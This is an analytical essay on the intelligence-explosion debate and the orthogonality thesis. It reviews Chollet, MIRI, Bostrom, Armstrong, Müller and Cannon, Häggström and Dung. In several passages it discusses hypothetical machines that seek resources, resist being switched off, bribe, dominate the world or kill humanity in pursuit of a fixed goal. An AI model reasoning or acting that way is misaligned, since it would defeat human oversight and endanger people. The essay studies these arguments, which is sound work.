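In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued mainly that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole designs AI, using books, computers and the work of countless people. This larger system has been improving itself for a long time, but he thought scientific progress had been only roughly linear because some part always becomes a bottleneck. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers him point by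 point.

MIRI replied that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and this did not prevent humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. Human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little from the achievements of the cleverest person about what a different kind of mind could do. AlphaGo Zero, a program given no records of human games, taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person.

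This is a good reply to the claim that dependence on a situation sets a low limit. But Go is unusually favourable, because a program can play against itself any number of times and the rules determine who won. An AI researcher, by contrast, often has to train a new model to find out whether an idea works.

Chollet also claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. MIRI answered that if researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up by only 50 times, but that would still be enormous. The figure of 50 was a guess, and it assumes that researchers spend very little time waiting. If a fraction s of the work cannot go any faster, the overall speed-up is

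1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/1000)

To get a fiftyfold speed-up, s must be about 2 percent. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster will not quite double their progress. They could choose smaller and quicker experiments, as MIRI expected, but how much that would help depends on how AI research works, not on the nature of intelligence.

### Feedback in AI research today

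Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough that progress could keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and chips. In their basic model, a more capable AI makes research more productive, better research reduces the computing power needed to train a model, and cheaper training makes the next model more capable. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one very weak link is enough to prevent acceleration.

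They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. From past data, they estimated that 1 percent more research effort makes training about 1 percent more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. Each point gained must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive to lead to at least one more point, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1.

The actual figure seems to be lower. In a survey by Anthropic, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assumed no gain in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model on the index, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. At that rate, one extra point leads to roughly another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points, so the feedback adds to progress but cannot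 sustain it.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is very rough. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would mean the loop is weaker than calculated. But they also assumed that training efficiency triples each year, and one of the estimates they list is a tenfold yearly gain. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. They also expect the productivity gain per point to rise as models improve.

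*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar threshold and adds that AI need not reach any particular level of capability to cross it. Good imagined an explosion beginning with a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. In the paper's model, the feedback could become self-amplifying earlier, before anyone noticed that progress had sped up. Progress could also be fast without self-amplifying feedback, for example because developers were buying more chips.

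The developers' measures are self-reported, and most of them track how much researchers use AI rather than how much faster research goes. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80 percent of its code, up from less than 5 percent. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the rise was steepest when staff gained access to a new model. All these figures could rise a great deal without a matching rise in discoveries.

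Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because choosing experiments badly could hold back a system that programs well. The company reported that its Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

The research organisation METR tested AI systems on a real research problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models an already fast version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The easy improvements had already been found, so the models might have done better on a newer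 problem.

Even a strong feedback loop might not improve every ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at messier work. Progress could also stall within AI research. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that stage's computing power by a factor of 100 would reduce the total by only about half, and further work on it would save almost nothing.

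However, a narrow system might discover a way for machines to learn from far fewer examples, which could also improve broad abilities. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

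## The orthogonality thesis and the kind of intelligence it speaks of

How quickly machines improve is a separate question from what they will try to do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine far more intelligent than any person might have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. Bostrom proposed the thesis in response to the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise a pointless or cruel goal and give it up.

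Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." Later writers call this instrumental intelligence. A burglar who works out when a house will be empty, plans a route and brings the right tools shows as much of it as the detective who catches him. The definition leaves out kindness and good judgement about what is worth doing. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to predict what machines would do, and a machine with terrible goals could still have enormous effects on the world.

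### The two axes and their exceptions

On Bostrom's graph of intelligence and final goals, each point is a possible agent. The intelligence axis shows how well the agent pursues its goal, and the other axis shows which goal it pursues. The goal axis is only metaphorical, since goals have no natural order from less to more.

He admits three exceptions. First, a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. With 10 bits of memory, an agent could distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, goals. Lincoln Cannon (2015), in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, argues that this changes the shape of the graph, because the range of possible goals widens as minds become more complex, so he calls intelligence and goals only semi-orthogonal. Cannon is right about simple minds, but the dispute is mostly about very intelligent machines, and he agrees that a complex mind could have simple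 or complex goals.

Second, a goal has to be part of how an agent makes decisions. If a machine stores the sentence "help the poor" but nothing it does depends on that sentence, helping the poor is not its goal. Connecting a goal to decisions may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Third, a mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

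In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis but conceded that, "taken literally," it is false. One of his counterexamples uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Suppose an agent wants to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. Becoming more intelligent would only replace that statement with another it could not prove. Armstrong also excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check.

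The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong leaves out less intelligent agents because we can always make an agent stupider. Lincoln Cannon's point limits this, since an agent that became simple enough would lose its goal too.

### Possible, likely and easy

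Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are logically possible. He says it might still be hard to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis can hold even if some designs cannot have some goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a cut-down version of AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises reward. This version can care only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal, so it could not have the goal of filling the world with diamonds. The thesis requires only that some possible agent could have that goal.

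*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a stronger wording, in which intelligence and final goals are "independent variables". In statistics, this would mean that an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals. If superintelligent machines were kind more often than simpler ones, this stronger claim would be false, but Bostrom's original thesis could still be true. We would also have some reason to worry less about the next machine.

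*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal. Armstrong likewise thinks the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning that they cannot rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

### Planning for any goal

The simplest argument for the thesis is that the same planning can serve different goals. Suppose a machine runs a steelworks and predicts the results of three plans:

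| | Paperclips (millions) | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 50 | 0 |
| **Plan B** | 20 | 3,000 |
| **Plan C** | 5 | 4,000 |

If the machine's only goal is to produce paperclips, it will choose plan A. If its only goal is to provide hospital beds, it will choose plan C. If its goal counts 1,000 beds as equal to 12 million paperclips, it will choose plan B, which is then worth 56 million paperclips, compared with 53 million for C and 50 million for A. The predictions are the same in each case, so changing the goal need not make the machine any worse at predicting or comparing results.

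Arbital makes a similar argument about people. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions. It would not need curiosity to do science, because it could see that science would help it make paperclips.

A weaker argument relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, and surely some of them describe minds that want paperclips. Arbital points out that, by the same reasoning, some describe minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but they may not be very intelligent. Wanting paperclips is different, as the steelworks example shows. A machine that was wrong about arithmetic would make bad predictions about how many beds it could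 produce, whereas one that wanted paperclips could predict the number correctly without caring about it.

Armstrong accepts that the argument is easiest to make for machines with a separate component that scores outcomes, since we could replace that component. Neural networks and human brains are not built this way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in comments on the Arbital article, thought the thesis's supporters were far too confident. He could imagine powerful systems being able to keep only some kinds of goals, such as goals about their own sensory data. But he thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that such systems could not keep, so the thesis could fail in a way that made machines more dangerous.

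### Hume and the man who ignores Tuesdays

One might object that an intelligent machine would learn which things are good and want different things as a result. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If I learn that a river is polluted, I will do something about it only if I also care about the people who drink from it, or about something else it affects. In a passage that Arbital quotes, Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom and Hume with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight.

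Philosophers still disagree about Hume's theory, so Bostrom offers three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

- Beliefs may motivate an agent, but a strong enough desire can override them. A smoker who believes he should stop may feel some pull to do so and still light a cigarette.
- Great intelligence may not bring the beliefs that motivate. A machine could know all about chemistry and human psychology without ever coming to believe that cruelty is wrong.
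- An intelligent system may be so unlike us that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

The third is the least helpful, because Bostrom has to add that someone could make this alien system pursue any given goal, which is close to what he is trying to prove.

He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, using an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what he will feel on any future Tuesday. On Monday he would rather suffer agony on Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit gives no reason for the indifference and treats it as a fact about the man.

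Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent. The man might be an excellent planner who books a painful operation for Tuesday and refuses to pay for an anaesthetic. Since he can predict that he will want to cancel on the morning of the operation, he might also pay in advance and give a friend his car keys.

Bostrom gives a similar answer about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them, a machine might have all the skills in his definition of intelligence but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. This answer works only if a mind can have those skills without that faculty, and defining intelligence narrowly does not prove that it can.

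### Armstrong's arguments

Armstrong sets aside the dispute about moral facts and asks which agents could exist. In theory, AIXI can pursue any goal whose progress can be converted into a reward signal, but no computer could run it. So Armstrong imagines a being with AIXI's impossible resources that designs the best machine that could exist in our world for some goal G. Someone who denies the thesis must say that, for some G, this designer would fail, a human society would fail even with a million years of well-funded effort, and neither training nor evolution could ever produce such a machine.

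These consequences make the thesis harder to deny, but they are not separate pieces of evidence. Armstrong acknowledges that they all follow from the claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, which would mean that even the best designer could not find one.

Armstrong's arguments about machines of roughly human ability are more concrete. People's goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a machine that copied a human mind could have any of them. We could extend the range by turning instrumental goals into final ones. Someone with a gun to their head may work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong suggests a program with one capable part whose only goal is survival and a simpler part that checks its progress towards the goal G and threatens to delete it, so that the program as a whole would pursue G.

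The orthogonality thesis is harder to defend for superintelligent machines, because the process that made them might push them all towards the same few goals. Armstrong replies that designers would try to prevent this, since a machine that abandoned their goal would be no use to them. He also asks why errors in design should lead to fewer goals rather than more.

Armstrong's best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If we connected it to a human-level machine with goal G, that machine could ask about each option and choose the one that best achieved G. Any superintelligence must be able to predict consequences for itself, so Armstrong finds it hard to believe that nobody could use this ability for other goals. But an opponent could say that a superintelligence with moral goals would refuse to answer, or lie,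 when it saw what the answers were for. The human-level machine might also fail to ask about the best plans.

For machines that people could build, Armstrong defends the weaker view that high intelligence puts very little constraint on final goals. He does not claim to have proved the orthogonality thesis itself for them.

### Agents that gain by changing their goals

An agent normally has a reason to keep its final goal. If a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips considers caring about ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is usually keeping its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and makes it an offer. If the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy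 it along with every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use such cases to distinguish two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in any environment. On the weak version, there is some environment in which they are compatible. (Arbital uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction.)

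Miller and his co-authors argue against the strong version by describing agents that would gain from visibly changing their own goals. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent that visibly gives itself an overwhelming aversion to accepting less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. In another example, a machine that wants more paperclips of any colour expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green ones. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

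They also imagine many equally advanced machines competing so fiercely that any machine slightly less competitive than its neighbours will die. Each machine can gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about something else, such as loyalty to allies. Unless the machines agree to stop, the survivors may end up with nearly the same goals. More intelligent machines would understand such situations better, so their goals would depend partly on their intelligence.

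Bostrom had already listed similar exceptions, including an agent that starts to value keeping its word so that others will trust it. These exceptions are good objections to the strong version of the thesis, but they don't refute the weak one, as Miller and colleagues accept. In most of the examples, an intelligent agent starts with an arbitrary goal and changes it only because the change serves that goal. Miller and colleagues also think that the full thesis holds for a machine so powerful that it need not care how others treat it, the kind that worries Bostrom most.

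### From one axis to many

Bostrom's graph has a single axis for intelligence, so critics of the single-scale claim may think they have refuted him. We can test this by replacing the axis with an ability profile and restating the thesis:

*Any attainable ability profile can go with more or less any final goal.*

The word "attainable" excludes profiles that no agent could have, such as excellent long-term planning with no memory. Even if we cannot rank a system that is better at translation against one that is better at chess, the planning argument suggests that each could use its skills either to raise money for famine relief or to make paperclips.

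The profile has to record what an agent can do when success would serve its goals. A machine that cares only about paperclips may play chess badly because it has no reason to win, so a fair test would offer it paperclips for winning. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence doesn't meet this condition, because a skilful agent that wants to avoid reward scores badly. Under this measure, an agent's final goal would partly determine its score, so intelligence and final goals could not vary freely.

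Most of the orthogonality thesis still holds if intelligence is several abilities rather than one general quality. Parfit's man could be good at planning and bad at arithmetic, or the reverse, and still be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares abilities one at a time, and so does Armstrong's definition of a superhuman machine, which must exceed the best human at all or almost all tasks. We can therefore say that a superintelligent machine could have terrible goals without placing intelligence on a single scale.

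If intelligence has no single scale, we cannot speak of "any level" of it, because most pairs of different ability profiles cannot be ranked. This is also a problem for anyone who says that a machine would abandon paperclips once it became intelligent enough. They have to explain which abilities would make it do so.

Bostrom's exception for minds that want to be stupid now applies to each ability separately. An agent that can modify itself and wants to be bad at chess will not stay good at chess, however good it is at everything else. Goals also affect which abilities an agent acquires. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge, and compares such an agent to the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock. Some ability profiles will therefore tend to occur with certain goals, but other combinations may still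 be possible.

### Abilities that might bring goals with them

The philosopher Leonard Dung writes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a critic of the thesis has to show that an agent cannot have, or cannot learn, some problem-solving ability unless it has particular final goals.

Skill at moral reasoning does not obviously pass this test. Dung imagines a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice, but feels no wish to act on any of it. Understanding other people is similar. A confidence trickster may predict exactly how much a widow will suffer from losing her savings, and still take them. If we define understanding her pain to include caring about it, he does not understand it, but he can predict her behaviour just as well.

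Judging goals is the most troublesome ability because the phrase can mean several things. A machine might judge whether its goals conflict with one another or whether it can achieve them, which is ordinary planning. It might also judge its goals by someone else's standard. In one of Häggström's examples, a machine whose only goal is to win at Go works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but carries on because obeying them is not one of its goals. A machine with almost any final goal could make either kind of judgement.

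But judging a goal can also mean recognising that it is not worth having and giving it up. An agent that was very good at this could not keep just any final goal, so if the profile includes this ability, the restated thesis is false for every profile with a high score on it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that general intelligence includes reflecting on goals. If they are right, Bostrom's definition leaves out part of what many people mean by "intelligence".

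A machine that could not judge goals well might still be just as good at science, persuasion and military planning. Arbital argues that if such a machine could surround a star with solar collectors, it would make no practical difference whether we called it intelligent. To show that the machine is impossible, a critic would need evidence that its other abilities depend on judging goals well, or that it could not learn them without acquiring certain values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests the second when it describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden."

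Evidence that intelligence has many dimensions does not establish either of these links. Intelligence could have fifty unrelated dimensions, each as useful for making paperclips as for curing disease. And even if it had only one dimension, the orthogonality thesis would be false if nobody could be highly intelligent without coming to care about other people.

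## Whether judging goals is part of intelligence

The argument that AI could destroy humanity combines two claims. The first is that people may build superintelligent machines and lose control of them. The second is that a machine at any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal, including a deadly one. Several critics object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two claims. Such a change can make an argument fail even if every statement in it is true. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that feathers can't be dark, because "light" refers first to weight and then to color.

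The critics also think that a superintelligent machine capable enough to escape our control could judge its own goals, and would probably give up a terrible one.

### Three meanings of one word

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the 2018 post that raised the dilemma about growth, finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book:

1. the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do
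2. a single measurable quantity, something like IQ
3. skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends

According to the post, Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion treats intelligence sometimes as the range of human abilities and sometimes as a single quantity. The next step, in which the machine becomes too powerful to stop, requires the whole range. Bostrom expects the machine to acquire six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. Means-ends skill would probably not be enough for all of these, according to the post. For example, a good planner might see that persuading a guard would help but be unable to write a persuasive letter.

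When Bostrom argues that the machine could have an absurd goal, he relies on means-ends skill alone. If intelligence covered everything people can do, it would include thinking about moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and questioning one's own desires. The post considers it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine good at all of this would go on believing that it had reason to pursue only paperclips. It rates each step of the argument under each meaning:

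| | All human abilities | A single quantity | Means-ends skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rapid growth in intelligence** | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| **All six superpowers** | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| **Absurd goals** | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| **No change of goals** | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every step likely, so the post concludes that Bostrom's argument fails. The post describes its own ratings as vague and subjective, and at least two of them are open to challenge. Means-ends skill includes prediction, and a machine that could accurately predict how the guard would react to each of a thousand letters could send the best one. Great skill at prediction might therefore provide most of the superpowers.

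The low rating for absurd goals also needs more support. An early commenter replied that someone can understand great novels, reason well about ethics and get on easily with others while wanting terrible things.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon developed the charge into a formal argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard case for catastrophe as follows:

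1. We can realistically expect superintelligent AI, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might cause human extinction.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like a person's intelligence but greater. The premise about goals is the orthogonality thesis, and it concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. Because the two premises use different meanings of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

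One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the orthogonality thesis should hold for both. Müller and Cannon answer that it would then hold only for the instrumental part of general intelligence. Likewise, a car's engine can drive it in any direction, including over a cliff, but a sensible driver won't steer it there.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. A machine with much greater general intelligence should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful.

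Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go better than any human already have a great deal of it within their game, but they aren't dangerous, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does this and works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might even conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to get them.

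Müller and Cannon think this ability to look beyond a task belongs to general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up one battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could widen its view like the general would not also ask whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

But the general has not changed her final goal, since she gives up the battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, and this adult probably wanted an enjoyable game all along. Omohundro's computer considers more than the board, but it does so for the sake of chess. These examples show that a capable agent must be able to reconsider its means, including some goals it has treated as fixed, but not that it must be willing to replace whatever it ultimately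 wants.

### The machine that plays Go

To illustrate their question, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which wants only to win. According to believers in the standard argument, they say, this machine could have the following thoughts:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances.
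- So would killing all humans.

But the machine supposedly couldn't have any of ten other thoughts. These include that winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore wrong, and that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this division between the thoughts it could and couldn't have arbitrary.

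An instrumental machine would need some of their ten thoughts. If it planned to dominate the world, it would have to know that this would make people suffer, since suffering people may fight back. It would also have to know that stabbing hurts. Another of the ten is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which the machine could accept for its own purposes. An agent with inconsistent preferences could pay $1 to swap an apple for a pear, $1 to swap the pear for a plum and $1 to swap the plum for the apple, and end up where it started with $3 less.

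The remaining thoughts are about what is right or important. Häggström replied that they might be "inaccessible" to the machine in two ways. It might be unable to consider whether killing everyone is bad, or it might consider the question and not conclude that killing everyone is bad. A superintelligent machine can consider anything that we can, so the first limitation would not apply. But greater intelligence can make some conclusions harder to reach. A very intelligent machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

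Häggström argues that some moral claims would be false by the Go machine's standard. If that standard is only the number of games it wins, an outcome is bad only if it leads to fewer wins. Killing everyone would then be neither good nor bad if the machine still won the same number of games.

This depends on defining "bad" by the machine's own standard. When people call a massacre bad, they usually don't mean that it frustrates the speaker's goals, and a superintelligent machine would know that. It might agree that the massacre was bad in the human sense, just as an anthropologist can say what counts as rude in a village without feeling any need to be polite there. Häggström also allows for this in his example of the Go machine that knows it is breaking the Ten Commandments and carries on.

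The machine could therefore have all ten thoughts and keep its goal. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence has no relation to the ability to reflect on goals. But as Dung points out, the thesis is about what a superintelligent agent might want, and under it such an agent could still be the best moral reasoner in the world.

### Four ways to keep a terrible goal

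Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a machine with general intelligence might go on pursuing a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, able but not inclined to, never willing to revise them, or willing to revise them but not to act on the new ones. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect, revise and act. Häggström considers each in turn:

- It can't reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a superintelligent machine can by definition do better than people in virtually every domain, including this one.
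- It can reflect but doesn't. A superintelligent machine would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing them well is part of planning. Whether it would think about its final goal is an open question. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent machine would do it more still, but the answer could depend on the machine's design.
- It reflects but never revises its goals. He thinks this is nearly right.
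- It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this, because by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve.

Dung mainly argues that comparing two goals requires a standard. A paperclip maker that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead still wants paperclips when it makes the comparison, so it will normally keep its goal, though threats and bargains can create exceptions. In Dung's example, someone who wants their football team to win has a reason to avoid changing that goal, because the change might lead them to join the other side and hurt their team.

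The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

But we can give this answer about any change of goal, whatever the machine does. That makes it true by definition that agents don't reason their way out of their final goals, and we learn nothing about which machines developers are likely to build. Müller and Cannon expect a machine that makes paperclips only until it finds a worthier goal. Such a machine may be much safer than one whose only goal is to make paperclips, though the two could behave identically for years.

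People are also hard to fit into this picture. A hunter may come to care about animals for their own sake and give up hunting, which looks like a change of final goals. Häggström suggests that people are flexible because they are confused about what they ultimately want, so they try one aim after another. He thinks the single-minded machine has a clearer view of itself, and compares its dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

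Dung offers two other explanations. One is that our final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. This doesn't fit people who go on hunger strike for a cause they value for its own sake. His other explanation, that machines may differ from us, is more convincing. The hunter shows that some minds can change their goals after reflection, but a machine whose only standard is the number of paperclips might reflect just as carefully and find no reason to change its goal.

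### If there are moral truths

Häggström's argument assumes that the machine has no standard except its own goal. It might have another if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. Philosophers who believe in such truths are called moral realists. He thinks three things would have to be true for morality to save us from a machine with a terrible goal:

1. There are objective moral truths.
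2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He accepts that if it is correct, most of his case fails. He also accepts that his answer to Lindenfors was partly circular, because it assumed that a machine could have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order denies.

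Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

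Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the Tall Order needs. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others say that stronger desires can override the motivation that a moral judgement provides.

Even the strongest kind of internalism may not make a superintelligence safe. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists would say that his professor, who gives excellent moral advice but feels no wish to follow it, doesn't sincerely judge that anything is wrong. They could say the same about a superintelligent machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but denying that it had made a genuine moral judgement wouldn't prevent the deaths.

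An internalist could answer that a machine which can't make genuine moral judgements lacks some knowledge and so isn't fully intelligent. That would set a stricter standard for calling a machine "superintelligent", but the machine would be no less dangerous unless it also needed genuine moral judgement to predict and defeat people.

Other philosophers have tried to connect reason and morality more directly. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong, and the twentieth-century philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts must value their own freedom and well-being, because they need both to achieve anything. They must therefore claim a right to both and, to be consistent, grant the same right to every other agent. If he was right, a machine that killed people for paperclips would be making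 a logical mistake. Critics usually attack the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. For example, a paperclip machine needs electricity, but it can get it without believing that anyone ought to provide it.

The political record of great scientists is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, though some people cite it. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had good reason to oppose Hitler whatever their intelligence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Even a strong tendency among people might come from our shared biology and upbringing, which a machine would not have.

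Even if the whole Tall Order were true, we might not be safe, because the machine would do what was morally best, and that might not include keeping us alive. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed this morality would have reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which the machine leaves us the Milky Way and does this everywhere else. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be best, though they don't advocate it.

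Even if there are moral truths, they might not fully determine a machine's goals. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, considers how a machine's goals may change and eventually settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, they could settle on almost any goal. Under the Tall Order, they could settle only on the goal that morality requires. There could instead be a moderate number of possible final goals, such as a dozen. Designers would then have to give the machine starting goals that would lead to a good final one.

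Nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, so Häggström concludes that it lowers the risk of extinction from AI but doesn't remove it. Suppose we think the risk would be 10 percent if the Tall Order were false, and that it has a 30 percent chance of being true. Even if we would be perfectly safe if it were true, the overall risk would be 0.7 × 10 percent, or 7 percent.

Müller and Cannon consider whether a believer in the standard argument could deny that any goal is better than another. They object that such a person could call extinction a risk only by their own ethics, and would have no way to discuss it with someone who welcomed it. Häggström, who doubts moral realism, calls this a straw man and says that he argues about ethics almost every day. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) similarly holds that ethics could be objective even if moral realism is false, and considers treating ethics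 as a work in progress. The designers of a machine built on this approach would still have to choose its starting values.

### Counting the choice of goals as intelligence

The critics could avoid arguing about moral truth by saying that choosing worthwhile goals is part of what "intelligence" means. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, favour something like this. They use "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. On this view, an agent can become more intelligent without getting better at working out what matters. They point out that we could instead count working out what matters as a form of intelligence.

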